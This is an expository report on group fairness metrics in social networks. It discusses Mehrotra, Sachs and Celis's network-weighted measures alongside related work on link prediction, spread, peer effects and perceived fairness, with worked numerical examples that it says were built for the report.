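# Group Fairness Metrics in Networks: The 2022 Paper by Anay Mehrotra, Jeff Sachs and L. Elisa Celis

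## What do group fairness metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers commonly judge the fairness of a decision system, such as a program that screens job applicants, by comparing how often members of different groups get the decision they want. *Revisiting Group Fairness Metrics: The Effect of Networks*, by Anay Mehrotra, Jeff Sachs and L. Elisa Celis, appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in 2022. It examines whether that comparison can mislead when the people being compared have ties to one another.

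A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats two or more groups of people. The groups are usually defined by attributes such as race or gender, and the decision is whether to give people something they want, such as a job, a loan or a university place. The online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* starts from the intuition that a person's result should not depend on their group, which it calls independence. Turning this intuition into a number also requires choosing which rate to equalise across groups, since there is more than one.

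Write Z for a person's group, Y = 1 for a person who is in fact qualified, and Ŷ = 1 for a person whom the system selects. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, give two of the most important conditions in this notation. Statistical parity, which they call demographic parity, is the condition that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

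P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 2)

The bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability that the system selects a person, given that the person belongs to group 1. Equal opportunity is the condition that qualified people in each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 2)

In Blandin and Kash's example of equal opportunity, a skilled job candidate should have the same chance of getting the job whatever their protected attribute. Real systems seldom satisfy either equation exactly, so in practice the metric is the difference between the two sides, or their ratio.

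Take a firm with 100 applicants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 8 |
| People hired | 40 | 10 |
| Qualified people hired | 40 | 8 |
| Hiring rate | 50% | 50% |
| Hiring rate among the qualified | 80% | 100% |

Statistical parity holds exactly, but equal opportunity fails by 20 percentage points, to the disadvantage of group 1, the larger group. Ten qualified applicants in group 1 don't get a job, while every qualified applicant in group 2 does, along with two unqualified ones.

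The two results differ because 62.5% of group 1 is qualified, compared with 40% of group 2. A group's overall hiring rate is the average of its rates among qualified and unqualified people, weighted by their shares of the group. For group 1 that gives 0.8 × 0.625 + 0 × 0.375 = 0.5, and for group 2 it gives 1 × 0.4 + (2/12) × 0.6 = 0.5. If the firm hired the same fraction t of qualified people from each group and no one else, its overall rates would be 0.625t and 0.4t, which are equal only when it hires nobody. To satisfy both conditions, it therefore has to hire some unqualified applicants. It could, for instance, hire 25 qualified and 15 unqualified people from group 1, and 4 qualified and 6 unqualified people from group 2, but few people would consider that an improvement.

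Each condition has well-known weaknesses. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn software toolkit, describes a company that selects people at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. This satisfies statistical parity, but more of the carelessly selected people then do badly, which gives their group a poor track record. Equal opportunity partly guards against this, but it requires knowing who is qualified, and Blandin and Kash point out that a decision can change who is qualified. For example, some people will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If a program's prediction that they will reoffend leads to a prison sentence, they do reoffend, and the people harmed by the prediction no longer count as "qualified".

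### One person, one count

These disputes are about whom to include in a rate. Both conditions give equal weight to everyone included. A group's hiring rate is the number of people hired divided by its n members, so each member has a weight of 1/n. One more hire raises the rate by 1.25 points in group 1 and by 5 points in group 2, whoever is hired. Equal opportunity uses the same calculation but includes only qualified members.

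Two qualified applicants in group 1 might differ in how many of the other 99 applicants they know. If the one who knows none was hired and the one who knows thirty was not, swapping their results would leave all four rates in the table unchanged. The rates would also stay the same if the hiring decisions were kept and all acquaintances among the hundred were redrawn at random, because neither formula has a term that refers to a pair of people.

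This indifference reflects a principle called symmetry, which is one of the basic requirements on a measure in the economic theory of inequality: the total must stay the same if people trade outcomes. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu, Usunier and colleagues, 2023) builds on that theory. Symmetry is a form of impartiality, so anyone who proposes to give some people's outcomes more weight than others' needs a reason. The reason has to come from what a person's connections do, for that person or for other people, because merely having more friends does not seem, at first sight, to justify extra weight.

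Blandin and Kash list four assumptions that definitions of group fairness usually leave unstated. The fourth is "Decisions for one individual do not impact other individuals." This assumption suits classification, the task for which researchers first devised the definitions, where a program labels one case at a time. It fails in other settings, and Blandin and Kash give the example of drawing electoral districts. How well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives in it, so nobody can judge one voter's assignment without looking at the assignments of others.

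Hiring can also break the assumption. If a new employee hears of the next vacancy and tells a friend, the firm's decision to hire the employee has changed the friend's prospects. This kind of effect is usually called spillover.

Blandin and Kash's own repair is to replace the decision Ŷ with a benefit W, the value of the result to the individual, and to require that each group has the same probability of reaching some minimum benefit τ:

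P(W ≥ τ | Z = 1) = P(W ≥ τ | Z = 2)

In their framework, W depends on the whole decision procedure, so it could in principle include the value of a friend's job. The analyst would still have to specify how much one person's job is worth to another, which requires knowing who has ties to whom. The equation also still counts each person's benefit once, with equal weight.

### What a position in a network is worth

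A social network is a set of people and the ties between them. Mathematically, each person is a node and each tie is a link, also called an edge. Centrality measures how important a person's position in the network is. Its simplest version is degree, the number of links a person has.

Other versions depend on more than a person's immediate contacts. Betweenness centrality, the starting point of *Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation* (Bashardoust, Friedler and colleagues, 2022), measures how often a person lies between others. For each pair of other people, it takes the fraction of the shortest chains of acquaintance joining them that run through that person, then adds up the fractions. For example, suppose two departments each have ten people who all know one another, and the only connection between the departments is an outsider who knows one person in each. The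 outsider has a degree of just 2 but a betweenness of 100, because all 100 pairs with one person from each department are connected only through the outsider. A department member who doesn't know the outsider has degree 9 and betweenness zero. So "well connected" can mean different things, and anyone designing a metric that accounts for position has to choose one.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be linked more often than dissimilar people. If a member of group 2 among the hundred applicants made acquaintances at random, about 19% of them would be in group 2, since 19 of the other 99 applicants are. If the true figure is 60%, the network is strongly homophilous. Sociologists have found homophily in friendship, marriage and work. Drawing on that research, Liu and colleagues report that race and ethnicity are its strongest sources in personal life, followed roughly in order by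 age, religion, education, occupation and gender. Fairness metrics divide people by several of these attributes, so a person's group is likely to be related to their position in the network, though a disadvantaged group can have a few very central members and an advantaged one can have isolated members.

The best-known benefit of a person's position in a network is help finding work. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that people hear of jobs through weak ties, meaning acquaintances outside their close circle, because close friends tend to know the same things. Rajkumar and colleagues later tested this in a large randomised experiment on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. According to *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), moderately weak ties helped people change jobs more than either strong or very weak ones. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025)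 calls this a "striking and unexpected deviation" from Granovetter's theory, which predicts that the weakest ties matter most. If the value of a tie rises and then falls with its strength, a fairness metric that only counts links is a rough measure of the opportunities that a position brings.

*Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues, 2019) describes insiders who hear of job openings, use them to advance and so gain still better connections, while outsiders who hear nothing find it hard to improve their standing. Bashardoust and colleagues add that a person's position in a network also affects influence, because a central person can spread opinions and research further than a peripheral one, and health, because people seldom act on advice from the mass media unless someone they know passes it on too. Both papers treat position as social capital, a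 resource in its own right.

This resource can produce a racial gap even where the employer has no racial motive. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2020) models a labour market that relies on referrals, in which some people have better access to information because they belong to a larger social group. Black workers in the model are worse off even though it includes neither of the usual economic explanations for discrimination, which are the employer's distaste for a group and the employer's use of group averages to guess at individual ability. The paper estimates a welfare gap of up to 3.2 percent, which it presents as a lower bound. That figure comes from a calibrated model, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes referrals.

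Networks also affect how fair a system looks to the people in it. In *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025), people can't see the overall rates, so they compare their own result with the average among nearby contacts. If a rejected applicant in group 2 has five friends who also applied, and four of them got jobs, the applicant sees a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. The size of such errors depends on how much people differ in their number of contacts, how strongly they tend to connect with others like them, and how often a person's contacts know each other. The errors shrink as people see further into the network. So even if an employer publishes a perfect score for statistical parity, applicants may have sincere reasons to doubt it.

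### The call for network-aware models

In this literature, the argument that people can be discriminated against for their position in a network goes back to a 2014 essay by danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick, *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination*. Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) recount its main example in *Fairness in Networks, a tutorial*. A site such as LinkedIn decides which users see which job information. If its algorithm relies on users' connections, it can disadvantage people because of whom they know, or because they know too few people, without using their race or gender.

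Anti-discrimination law has trouble with such a case because it relies on protected classes, which are groups named in a statute. The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes boyd, Levy and Marwick's view that the protected class remains a fundamental concept but "may be incomplete" when discrimination follows people's positions in networks. In a passage that Liu and colleagues quote, the three also called for new ethical, legal or social models that "intentionally account for networks" as well as individuals and groups.

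Computer scientists who have taken up the call disagree on what should be equal. *Fairness across Network Positions in Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms* (2019) treats network position much as other audits treat race, and examines whether a program that detects online bullying serves peripheral users as well as central ones. Peripheral users may be doubly disadvantaged, because they tend to suffer more bullying and also tend to leave less data for the program to learn from. Fish and colleagues, including boyd, use no groups in their objective and try to raise the chance of receiving information for whoever has the lowest chance. Mehrotra and colleagues keep the familiar groups but, by Liu and colleagues' account, weight outcomes by network position in one measure and assess the diversity of interactions between groups in another.

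## What do Mehrotra, Sachs and Celis propose to measure?

Mehrotra and colleagues propose two measures. Intra-network fairness is equality of outcomes between groups when each outcome is weighted by the person's position in the network. Inter-group fairness measures how diverse the interactions between groups are. Both definitions follow the summary by Liu and colleagues, who describe the measures in words. The formulas and the eight-person network used here to illustrate them were invented for this report.

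Liu and colleagues note that work of this kind generally requires data on both people's ties and their sensitive attributes, such as race or gender.

### Outcomes weighted by position

Let cᵢ be the weight of person i, for instance their degree. A simple way to turn the first idea into a number is to add up the weights of the selected people in a group and divide by the weights of all its members:

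R(g) = Σ cᵢŶᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Both sums run over the members of group g, and Ŷᵢ is 1 if the system selects person i and 0 otherwise. When all the weights are equal, R(g) is the ordinary selection rate, and statistical parity requires it to be the same in each group. The same weights can be used to measure equal opportunity if both sums include only qualified people.

Suppose that groups A and B have four members each. In group A, A1 knows A2, A3 and A4, and A2 also knows A3. In group B, B1 knows B2, B3 and B4, and B2 also knows B3. Across the groups, A1 knows B1 and A2 knows B2, which makes ten ties in all. An employer hires A1, A2, B3 and B4.

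| Group A | Degree | Hired? | Group B | Degree | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | Yes | B1 | 4 | No |
| A2 | 3 | Yes | B2 | 3 | No |
| A3 | 2 | No | B3 | 2 | Yes |
| A4 | 1 | No | B4 | 1 | Yes |

Half of each group gets a job, so statistical parity holds. The degrees in each group add up to 10. The new employees' degrees add up to 7 in group A and 3 in group B, so the degree-weighted rates are 70% and 30%.

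The gap comes from the covariance between weight and selection, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The weighted rate equals the ordinary rate plus this covariance divided by the average weight. In group A the average degree is 2.5 and the covariance is 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5/2.5 = 0.7. In group B the covariance is −0.5, which gives 0.3. So this measure adds to statistical parity by also comparing how closely selection follows connections in the two groups.

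*Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* (2021) describes two ways to compare the connections of a minority and a majority from the network alone. Power inequality is the minority's average degree divided by the majority's, so a value of 1 means equality. The moment glass ceiling compares the averages of the squared degrees, which makes it sensitive to hubs, the few people with very many ties. Groups A and B have identical degrees, so neither comparison would reveal the problem. Their hiring rates are also equal, so the disparity lies entirely in which members of each group got the jobs.

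Selection can be correlated with network position even when nobody intends it. Liu and colleagues used their own method to spread favourable labels more evenly through two real networks. Among 1,222 political blogs, the less connected ones were more likely to have a favourable label. Among 339 people who exchanged emails at a European research institution, the better-connected people were generally more likely to have one. The covariance term is therefore unlikely to be zero in practice, and its sign is hard to predict.

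The measure does less for isolated people than you might expect from its name. If the employer had hired A1, A2, B1 and B2, both weighted rates would have been 70%, even though it would not have hired any of the four least connected people. Intra-network fairness compares groups, whereas the audit of cyberbullying detection compared central people with peripheral ones.

Dividing by the group's own total weight also has a drawback, because it cancels out any difference between the groups in average degree. If everyone in one group has ten ties, everyone in the other has five, and the employer hires half of each, both weighted rates are 50%. Dividing by the number of members instead gives 5 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues' wording fits either version. Dividing by members is right for somebody who thinks an employer should make up for a network that already favours one group, while dividing by total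 weight is right for somebody who thinks the employer should answer only for its own choices.

### Which weights?

Degree is only one possible weight. Closeness centrality, another common one, is higher for people who can reach everyone else in fewer steps. It is 1 divided by the sum of a person's distances to all the others, where distance is the number of ties in the shortest chain. Betweenness, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest chains between others, is 9.5 for A1, 2.5 for A2 and zero for A3 and A4, with the same values in group B. The same four hires then give very different results:

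| Weight | Group A | Group B | Gap in points (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Closeness | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Degree | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Betweenness | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1/degree | 28% | 72% | −44 |

Whether there is a gap can also depend on the choice of centrality. If the employer hires A1, A4, B2 and B3, the degree-weighted rates are both 50%, but the betweenness-weighted rates are 79% and 21%. An employer free to pick the centrality after seeing the results could often find one that made them look good.

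There is no agreed standard on this. *FairSNA* (2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, describes fairness constraints for ranking people by centrality as "not yet well defined". It gives the example of a Dutch school, where both degree and PageRank, which also accounts for how important a person's contacts are, put more members of large communities near the top. Centrality weights can therefore favour a large group, and an analyst who uses them without dividing by each group's total carries that advantage into the fairness metric.

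The ties are uncertain too. *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (2019) points out that the same people can have quite different centralities depending on how the analyst defines a link. Friendship, email and shared projects would each give a different network for the same office. Liu and colleagues add that how researchers collect and sample network data biases any fairness measure based on it. In the example, suppose the data had missed two ties, A3 to A4 and B3 to B4. With those ties included, the degree-weighted rates are 7/12 and 5/12, and the gap falls from 40 points to 17. Both ties are between less connected people, whose ties a survey or a company's email log may well be more likely to miss.

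An analyst could reduce these measurement problems by fixing the definition of a tie in advance and reporting several centralities. The last row of the table shows a more basic difficulty, because the reasons for departing from equal weights can conflict. If a job does more good when it goes to a well-connected person, who can tell many others about the next vacancy, then weights should rise with degree, and group B has grounds to complain. If instead a job matters more to people who have few other ways of finding one, then weights should fall with degree, for example as 1/degree, and group A has grounds to complain.

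The same group is worse off under all three centralities in the table, but which group is worse off depends on whether the weights rise or fall. An auditor therefore can't treat the choice of weights as a technical detail. The choice is partly empirical, because the case for rising weights depends on how far the benefits of a job travel along ties. It also depends on how much priority people who have less should get, which can't be settled with network data.

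### Diversity of ties between groups

Liu and colleagues illustrate inter-group fairness, which doesn't involve selection, with the diversity of connections in a hiring network relative to protected groups. One could ask, for instance, whether the people who recommend job candidates have contacts outside their own group.

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, cite research finding that closed circles of men supply more job leads and higher-status connections than the networks of women and minorities. They quote one estimate that white women receive 33% fewer job leads on average.

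The simplest measure of diversity is the share of ties that cross between groups, which is 2 in 10 in the eight-person network. That share means little until it is compared with the share expected if ties formed at random. Eight people form 28 possible pairs, of which 16 cross between the groups, so the expected share is about 57%. In the earlier example, with 80 job applicants in one group and 20 in the other, only 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs cross, or 32%. A cross-group share of 32% would therefore match chance among the applicants but indicate strong separation in the eight-person network.

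Assortativity, a standard measure in network science, corrects for this. It is the correlation between the attributes of the two people joined by a tie. It is 1 when all ties are within groups and about 0 when group membership makes no difference to ties. In the eight-person network it is 0.6. Liu and colleagues report 0.81 for political party among the blogs and 0.72 for department in the email network. For the music services they studied, they report 0.90 for country among Last.fm users in Asia and 0.02 for gender among Deezer users in Europe.

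By this standard, Deezer's network is almost perfectly mixed by gender. But Liu and colleagues observe that people make very few connections on Deezer and mostly use it to listen to music. Mixed ties are useful in a hiring network because people can share things like news of a vacancy through them. A network can score very well for diversity even when its ties provide no such benefit.

The two measures can change independently, so an employer can't use a good result on one as evidence about the other. Suppose A1 and A2 lose touch, B1 and B2 lose touch, A1 gets to know B2, and A2 gets to know B1. Cross-group ties double from 2 in 10 to 4 in 10, and assortativity falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Everyone's degree stays the same, so the degree-weighted hiring rates are still 70% and 30%. Hiring different people would change those rates but not the diversity of ties, at least until the new colleagues made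 friends.

### Inequality that a two-way comparison misses

A measure of diversity between groups can improve while inequality inside a group persists. Suppose A1, who already has the most ties in group A, also gets to know B2 and B3. The share of cross-group ties rises from 2 in 10 to 4 in 12, but A1 now has six ties while A4 still has one.

Researchers have worked out this problem most fully for link prediction, the task of predicting which missing or future ties a network is likely to have. Social networking sites use it to recommend contacts. Much of the work on fair link prediction relies on what researchers call dyadic fairness, which compares pairs of people within the same group with pairs from different groups:

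|P(Ŷ = 1 | same group) − P(Ŷ = 1 | different groups)|

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the program predicts a tie between the two people. This measures a program's predictions, whereas inter-group fairness concerns the interactions themselves, so an objection to one need not apply to the other. But the objection does apply to any version of inter-group fairness that sorts ties into the same two kinds.

Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, object that dyadic fairness does not account for what happens within groups, especially the "rich get richer" effect, in which a program predicts more ties between people who already have many. They study graph convolutional networks, neural networks that describe each person by combining information from their neighbours. For a common version of these networks, they prove that the expected score for a tie between two members of the same group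 is roughly proportional to √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of ties the two people have within the group. A person with four times as many of these ties as a colleague therefore gets about twice the expected score with any third member of the group. The result assumes that the groups have few ties to each other and that each is well connected internally.

Their example is a small network of computer scientists and physicists. Within computer science, the men have an average of 3 ties to others in the field and the women have 1.25, so a program that recommends collaborators would suggest the men more often. If people follow the recommendations, the gap grows. The network could fully satisfy dyadic fairness between the two fields the whole time, because that measure doesn't take gender into account.

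Subramonian and colleagues therefore propose a second comparison within each field. They take the average score for a tie between a man in the field and anyone in it, then subtract the same average for women. They confirmed the bias on real citation, collaboration and social networks. It also appeared in a second version of the design, though their theory allowed that it might not. A simple penalty during training reduced the disparity, which suggests that the main obstacle is developers' failure to measure it.

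Mattos and colleagues found that the two-way comparison can also hide a difference between the groups it is meant to protect. Two groups form three kinds of pair, and dyadic fairness merges the two same-group kinds. In the eight-person network, 18 pairs have no tie yet: two within group A, two within group B and 14 across the groups. Suppose a program recommends both pairs in group A, neither pair in group B and seven of the 14 across. That is half of the same-group pairs and half of the cross-group pairs, so dyadic fairness holds exactly, even though the recommendation rate is 100% within group A and 0% within group B.

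The share of cross-group ties has the same weakness. If all four members of group A knew one another and the other four ties ran between the groups, the share would double to 4 in 10, even though no two members of group B would know each other.

A further problem is order. People mostly look at the first few recommendations, but the dyadic formula gives the same result wherever in the list each kind of pair appears. Mattos and colleagues describe a list of ten recommendations that has the right proportion of each kind of pair but puts the same-group pairs at the top. They recommend a measure from research on search rankings, normalised cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL):

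NDKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

For each position k in the list, π̂ₖ is the mix of the three kinds of pair down to that point, π is the target mix, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Dividing by log₂(k + 1) makes the top of the list count most, and Z scales the weights to add up to 1. By this measure, several existing methods for fair link prediction balanced accuracy and fairness poorly. Mattos and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate predictor for each kind of pair and then merges the three rankings, did better.

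One problem with many older methods is that they try to make the description of each person fair and expect fair ties to follow. Many graph neural networks give the same description to people whose surroundings have the same shape. In the eight-person network, A2 and B2 are mirror images, so a model of this type that used only the ties would give the same score to a tie between A4 and A2 as to one between A4 and B2, although the first would stay within the group and the second would cross groups.

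Separating the three kinds of pair would also improve inter-group fairness, but NDKL is a poor substitute for it. NDKL's target π is the existing mix of ties. In the eight-person network, that mix is 40% within group A, 40% within group B and 20% across groups, so a program that recommended more than 20% cross-group pairs would move away from the target and score worse. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a program from adding its own bias. Someone who thinks the existing separation is itself unfair, as a measure of diversity in a hiring network seems to presuppose, would need a different target, such as the mix that random ties would produce.

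## Does the verdict also change when outcomes spread?

If jobs are weighted by degree because well-connected people can pass benefits on, the weights are incomplete. They reflect how much a person can pass on, but not who receives it.

In the eight-person network, the employer hires A1, A2, B3 and B4. Suppose each new employee passes one unit of benefit, such as news of a vacancy, along each tie. This is an extra assumption, since neither of Mehrotra and colleagues' measures includes a model of spread, according to Liu and colleagues' summary.

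| | Units its new employees send | Units its members receive |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7 | 5 |
| Group B | 3 | 5 |

Two of the seven units from group A go to B1 and B2, while all three units from group B stay in group B. Each group therefore receives 5 units, although the degree-weighted rates are 70% and 30%. To predict how much a group receives, an analyst would have to weight each new employee by their number of ties to that group, not their total number of ties.

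The split therefore depends on the ties between the groups. After the earlier rewiring, which doubled the cross-group ties without changing anyone's degree, group A receives 3 units and group B receives 7. Someone who cares about spillover would say group B is better off, the opposite of what one would conclude from the weighted rates.

If we count units, we also assume that three tips are worth three times as much as one. In the original network, B1 gets three tips, while B3 and B4 get none. If we count only whether a person gets at least one tip, tips reach all of group A and half of group B. But B3 and B4 already have jobs, and everyone in either group who is still looking for one hears of the vacancy. So the same hires can look equal or unequal depending on what spreads and who can use it.

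The difference between sending and receiving is clearest when the senders and receivers are different kinds of thing. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) consider environmental policy in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*. In a bipartite network, links run only between two kinds of node, such as from power stations to the towns downwind. Fairness there has to concern the people who breathe the air, not the share of power stations with new filters.

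### Vaccines in a simulated epidemic

James Atwood and three colleagues at Google studied spread through simulation in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*. Each simulated person is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible person with k infected contacts catches the disease with probability

1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ

where τ is the chance that a single infected contact passes it on. If τ is 0.5, one infected contact gives a risk of 50% and two give 75%. A health agency can vaccinate susceptible people as the disease spreads, and the researchers compare how many days each person can expect to be ill.

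One network is a chain of eleven people with a single vaccine. Without it, the person in the middle expects the most sick days and the people at the ends the fewest. Giving everyone the same chance of the vaccine, which is statistical parity in its simplest form, leaves this pattern in place. If the agency has to choose before anyone falls ill, no policy can equalise expected sick days, even with a lottery. The researchers contrast this with classification, where adding randomness to decisions can always produce equal opportunity.

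A solution exists if the agency can wait to see who falls ill first. It leads to more illness on average than the most effective policy, but it leaves nobody worse off than random allocation would.

The paper's most realistic network consists of friendships among 34 members of a karate club. Without vaccination, the club's total sick days averaged 58.01 over 1,000 simulated epidemics. Vaccinating the most central people first cut this average to between 25.17 and 25.61, depending on which of three centrality measures the agency used. The choice of measure, which mattered so much in the eight-person example, barely affects the total here, though it changes individual burdens.

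When central people were vaccinated first, those of intermediate centrality did worst. They have enough contacts to be at risk but too few to get an early vaccine. The same pattern appeared in an artificial network of 100 people with a few highly connected hubs. Comparing two groups would not reveal this unless the groups differed in how many people of intermediate centrality they had. The researchers call the work exploratory, and it assumes that the agency knows every tie and every infection.

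### When averages hide one-sided results

Expected sick days are averages over many epidemics, but a population lives through only one. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for information campaigns. An organiser chooses a few people, called seeds, to receive a message first. Everyone who gets the message has one chance to pass it to each contact, and succeeds with probability p. Equity, a common fairness condition, requires the same expected share of people to be reached in each group.

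In one campaign, a single coin toss decides whether everybody hears the message or nobody does. In another, a separate toss for each of two groups decides whether that whole group hears it. Both campaigns satisfy equity because the expected reach is 50% for each group. But with separate tosses, half of all runs reach everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

Chowdhary and colleagues' alternative, mutual fairness, compares the groups within each run before averaging:

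Mutual fairness = E[1 − |x₁ − x₂|]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the shares of group 1 and group 2 that the message reaches, and E is the average over runs. The score is 1 with the single coin and 0.5 with the separate coins. If one coin flip determined which group heard the message, the score would be 0, though equity would still hold.

They ran 1,000 simulations per setting on real networks, including school friendships, an Indian village and Instagram. In the village, where the groups were Telugu and Kannada speakers, raising p when it was below 0.5 improved equity somewhat but sharply reduced mutual fairness. In a citation network, some seeds gave similar average reach in both groups even though many runs almost entirely missed one of them. Those groups were physics papers on two topics, so the result shows that real networks can produce the problem, but not that it has harmed anyone.

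Chowdhary and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that adjusts a starting set of seeds to balance mutual fairness against reach. Its results on the citation network were:

| Choice of seeds | Average reach | Mutual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | 17.3% | 0.803 |
| Highest degree, then adjusted | 24.0% | 0.940 |
| Greedy search for reach | 31.8% | 0.898 |
| Greedy search, then adjusted | 25.0% | 0.945 |

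Adjusting the highest-degree seeds improved both fairness and reach. Adjusting the greedy seeds raised fairness by 0.047 but reduced reach by about a fifth, which is a considerable loss if the message is about health. Any evaluation must give some weight to reach, because a campaign that reaches nobody has a perfect mutual fairness score.

Whether mutual fairness is the right standard depends on how often the campaign runs and whether its benefits can be shared. If an organiser sends out job news every week, one-sided runs can even out over a year, and equal expected reach may be enough. With a single flood warning, no later run can make up for a one-sided result. When the benefit can't be shared, as in a lottery for one scholarship, an unequal result is unavoidable. Most people would call the lottery fair because everyone had an equal chance beforehand, but a measure based on each result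 doesn't take those chances into account.

### Discrimination through other people's attributes

Ties can also affect the decision itself. A lender might judge borrowers partly by their contacts, so that one person's race or gender changes another's chance of a loan. Like spillover from a decision, this breaks the assumption that people can be judged one at a time, but it happens before anyone gets the money.

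*Your Neighbor Matters* (2024) counts a decision model as fair only if it meets two conditions. Self-fairness requires that changing a person's own sensitive attribute, with the neighbours' attributes fixed, does not change the decision. Peer-fairness requires the same when the neighbours' attributes change and the person's own stays fixed.

To see how statistical parity can miss a violation, suppose that 80% of each group have contacts mostly from their own group, and that a lender approves loans at these rates:

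| Borrower | Contacts mostly in group A | Contacts mostly in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 58% | 18% |
| Group B | 82% | 42% |

The lender approves 50% of each group, so statistical parity holds. But belonging to group A lowers a borrower's chance of approval by 24 percentage points, and having contacts mostly in group A raises it by 40. The two effects cancel in the group averages because borrowers tend to have contacts in their own group.

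*Your Neighbor Matters* concludes that classical metrics can't capture unfairness from peer effects. This is true in the sense that they can't identify peer effects as the cause, but they can sometimes detect the result. Suppose the lender ignored the borrower's own group and approved 70% of people with contacts mostly in group A and 30% of the rest. Approval rates would be 62% for group A and 38% for group B, and an audit comparing them would find the gap. The auditor might then tell the lender to stop using borrowers' own group, which the lender already ignores, so the gap would remain.

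The paper estimates both effects with a doubly robust method, which combines two statistical models and can remain accurate if one of them is wrong. The researchers then penalise the two effects while training the decision model, and they test this on synthetic and real data.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, instead compare a world in which everyone belongs to one group with a world in which everyone belongs to the other. In the lending example, the approval rate would be 58% if everyone were in group A and 42% if everyone were in group B. The total effect of 16 points is the sum of −24 and +40, so a single total can hide large effects in opposite directions. But Dai and colleagues point out that people with different surroundings respond differently to their neighbours, which standard causal methods do not allow for.

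Both approaches imagine changing people's attributes while their ties stay the same. This is awkward in a homophilous network, because if a borrower had belonged to another group, they would probably have had different friends.

### What people can see of others' results

People also learn about others' results through their ties. In the model from *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (2020), a person considers a decision fair if their own result is at least as good as they would expect from their neighbours' results. In *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, Arthur Charpentier uses the average among neighbours as this expectation and compares groups by the share of members who consider the decision fair.

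For a yes-or-no decision, a successful applicant always regards the decision as fair, because the average success rate among their contacts cannot exceed 100%. A rejected applicant regards it as fair only if none of their contacts succeeded. The share of a group that regards the decision as fair therefore equals the group's selection rate plus the share of its members who were rejected and see no successful contact. Under statistical parity, selection rates are equal across groups, so only the second share can create a gap between them.

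Suppose the employer in the eight-person network hires A2, A3, B1 and B2. A4's only contact is A1, who is also rejected, so A4 regards the decision as fair. The other three rejected applicants each know someone who was hired, so they regard it as unfair. In total, 75% of group A and 50% of group B regard the decision as fair, even though the employer hires half of each group. If people could also see the results of their contacts' contacts, A4 would learn about A2 and A3, and both figures would be 50%.

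Charpentier proves that this happens generally for actual yes-or-no results. In a connected network, people who can see far enough see everyone, and the share of each group that is content settles at its selection rate, unless the decision selects nobody, in which case everyone regards it as fair. People can therefore be content because nobody was selected or because they don't know who was, and an employer could increase contentment by keeping applicants apart.

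Convergence is weaker if people compare their chances rather than their results. The later journal version makes this distinction explicit. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% chance of a job, while half of group B have a 90% chance and the rest have 10%. The average is 50% in each group. Even if people know everyone's chances, all of group A will find their own chance at least average, but only half of group B will.

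Charpentier also argues that homophily widens the perceived gap. The main term in the 2025 proof disappears when statistical parity holds exactly, as stated in the paper, but an effect of degree can remain. If well-connected people succeed more often, success looks more common than it is because more people see them. Averaged over all ties, the excess is the covariance between degree and success divided by the average degree, which is also the difference between a degree-weighted hiring rate and an ordinary one.

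The degree-weighted rate therefore also accurately measures how successful each group looks to the people connected to it. When the employer hires A1, A2, B3 and B4, members of group A appear ten times among other people's contacts, and seven of those appearances are by someone with a new job. For group B, the figure is three in ten. These rates of 70% and 30% are still poor measures of what each group receives.

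The simulations are weaker evidence than the proofs. The 2025 version reports that in networks of 400 people, the perceived gap grows almost linearly with homophily while the real gap stays near zero. But 70% of each simulated outcome comes from a distribution whose average is 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B, which should produce a real gap of about 23 points. According to the journal version, the simulations don't impose parity, and the perceived gap can shrink when homophily is very high because people then have few contacts in the other group to compare themselves with. Neither version tests the model against the opinions of real applicants.

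### The data these measures need

Each measure requires an auditor to know, or to assume, more than the decisions and the group of each person:

| Measure | Ties | Group labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | No | Yes | None |
| Degree-weighted rates | Yes | Yes | None |
| Mutual fairness | Yes | Yes | A model of spread, including p |
| Self-fairness and peer-fairness | Yes | Yes, including neighbours' | A causal model |
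| Perceived fairness | Yes | Yes | How far people can see |
| Liu and colleagues' measure | Yes | No | Ties that reflect the sensitive attribute |

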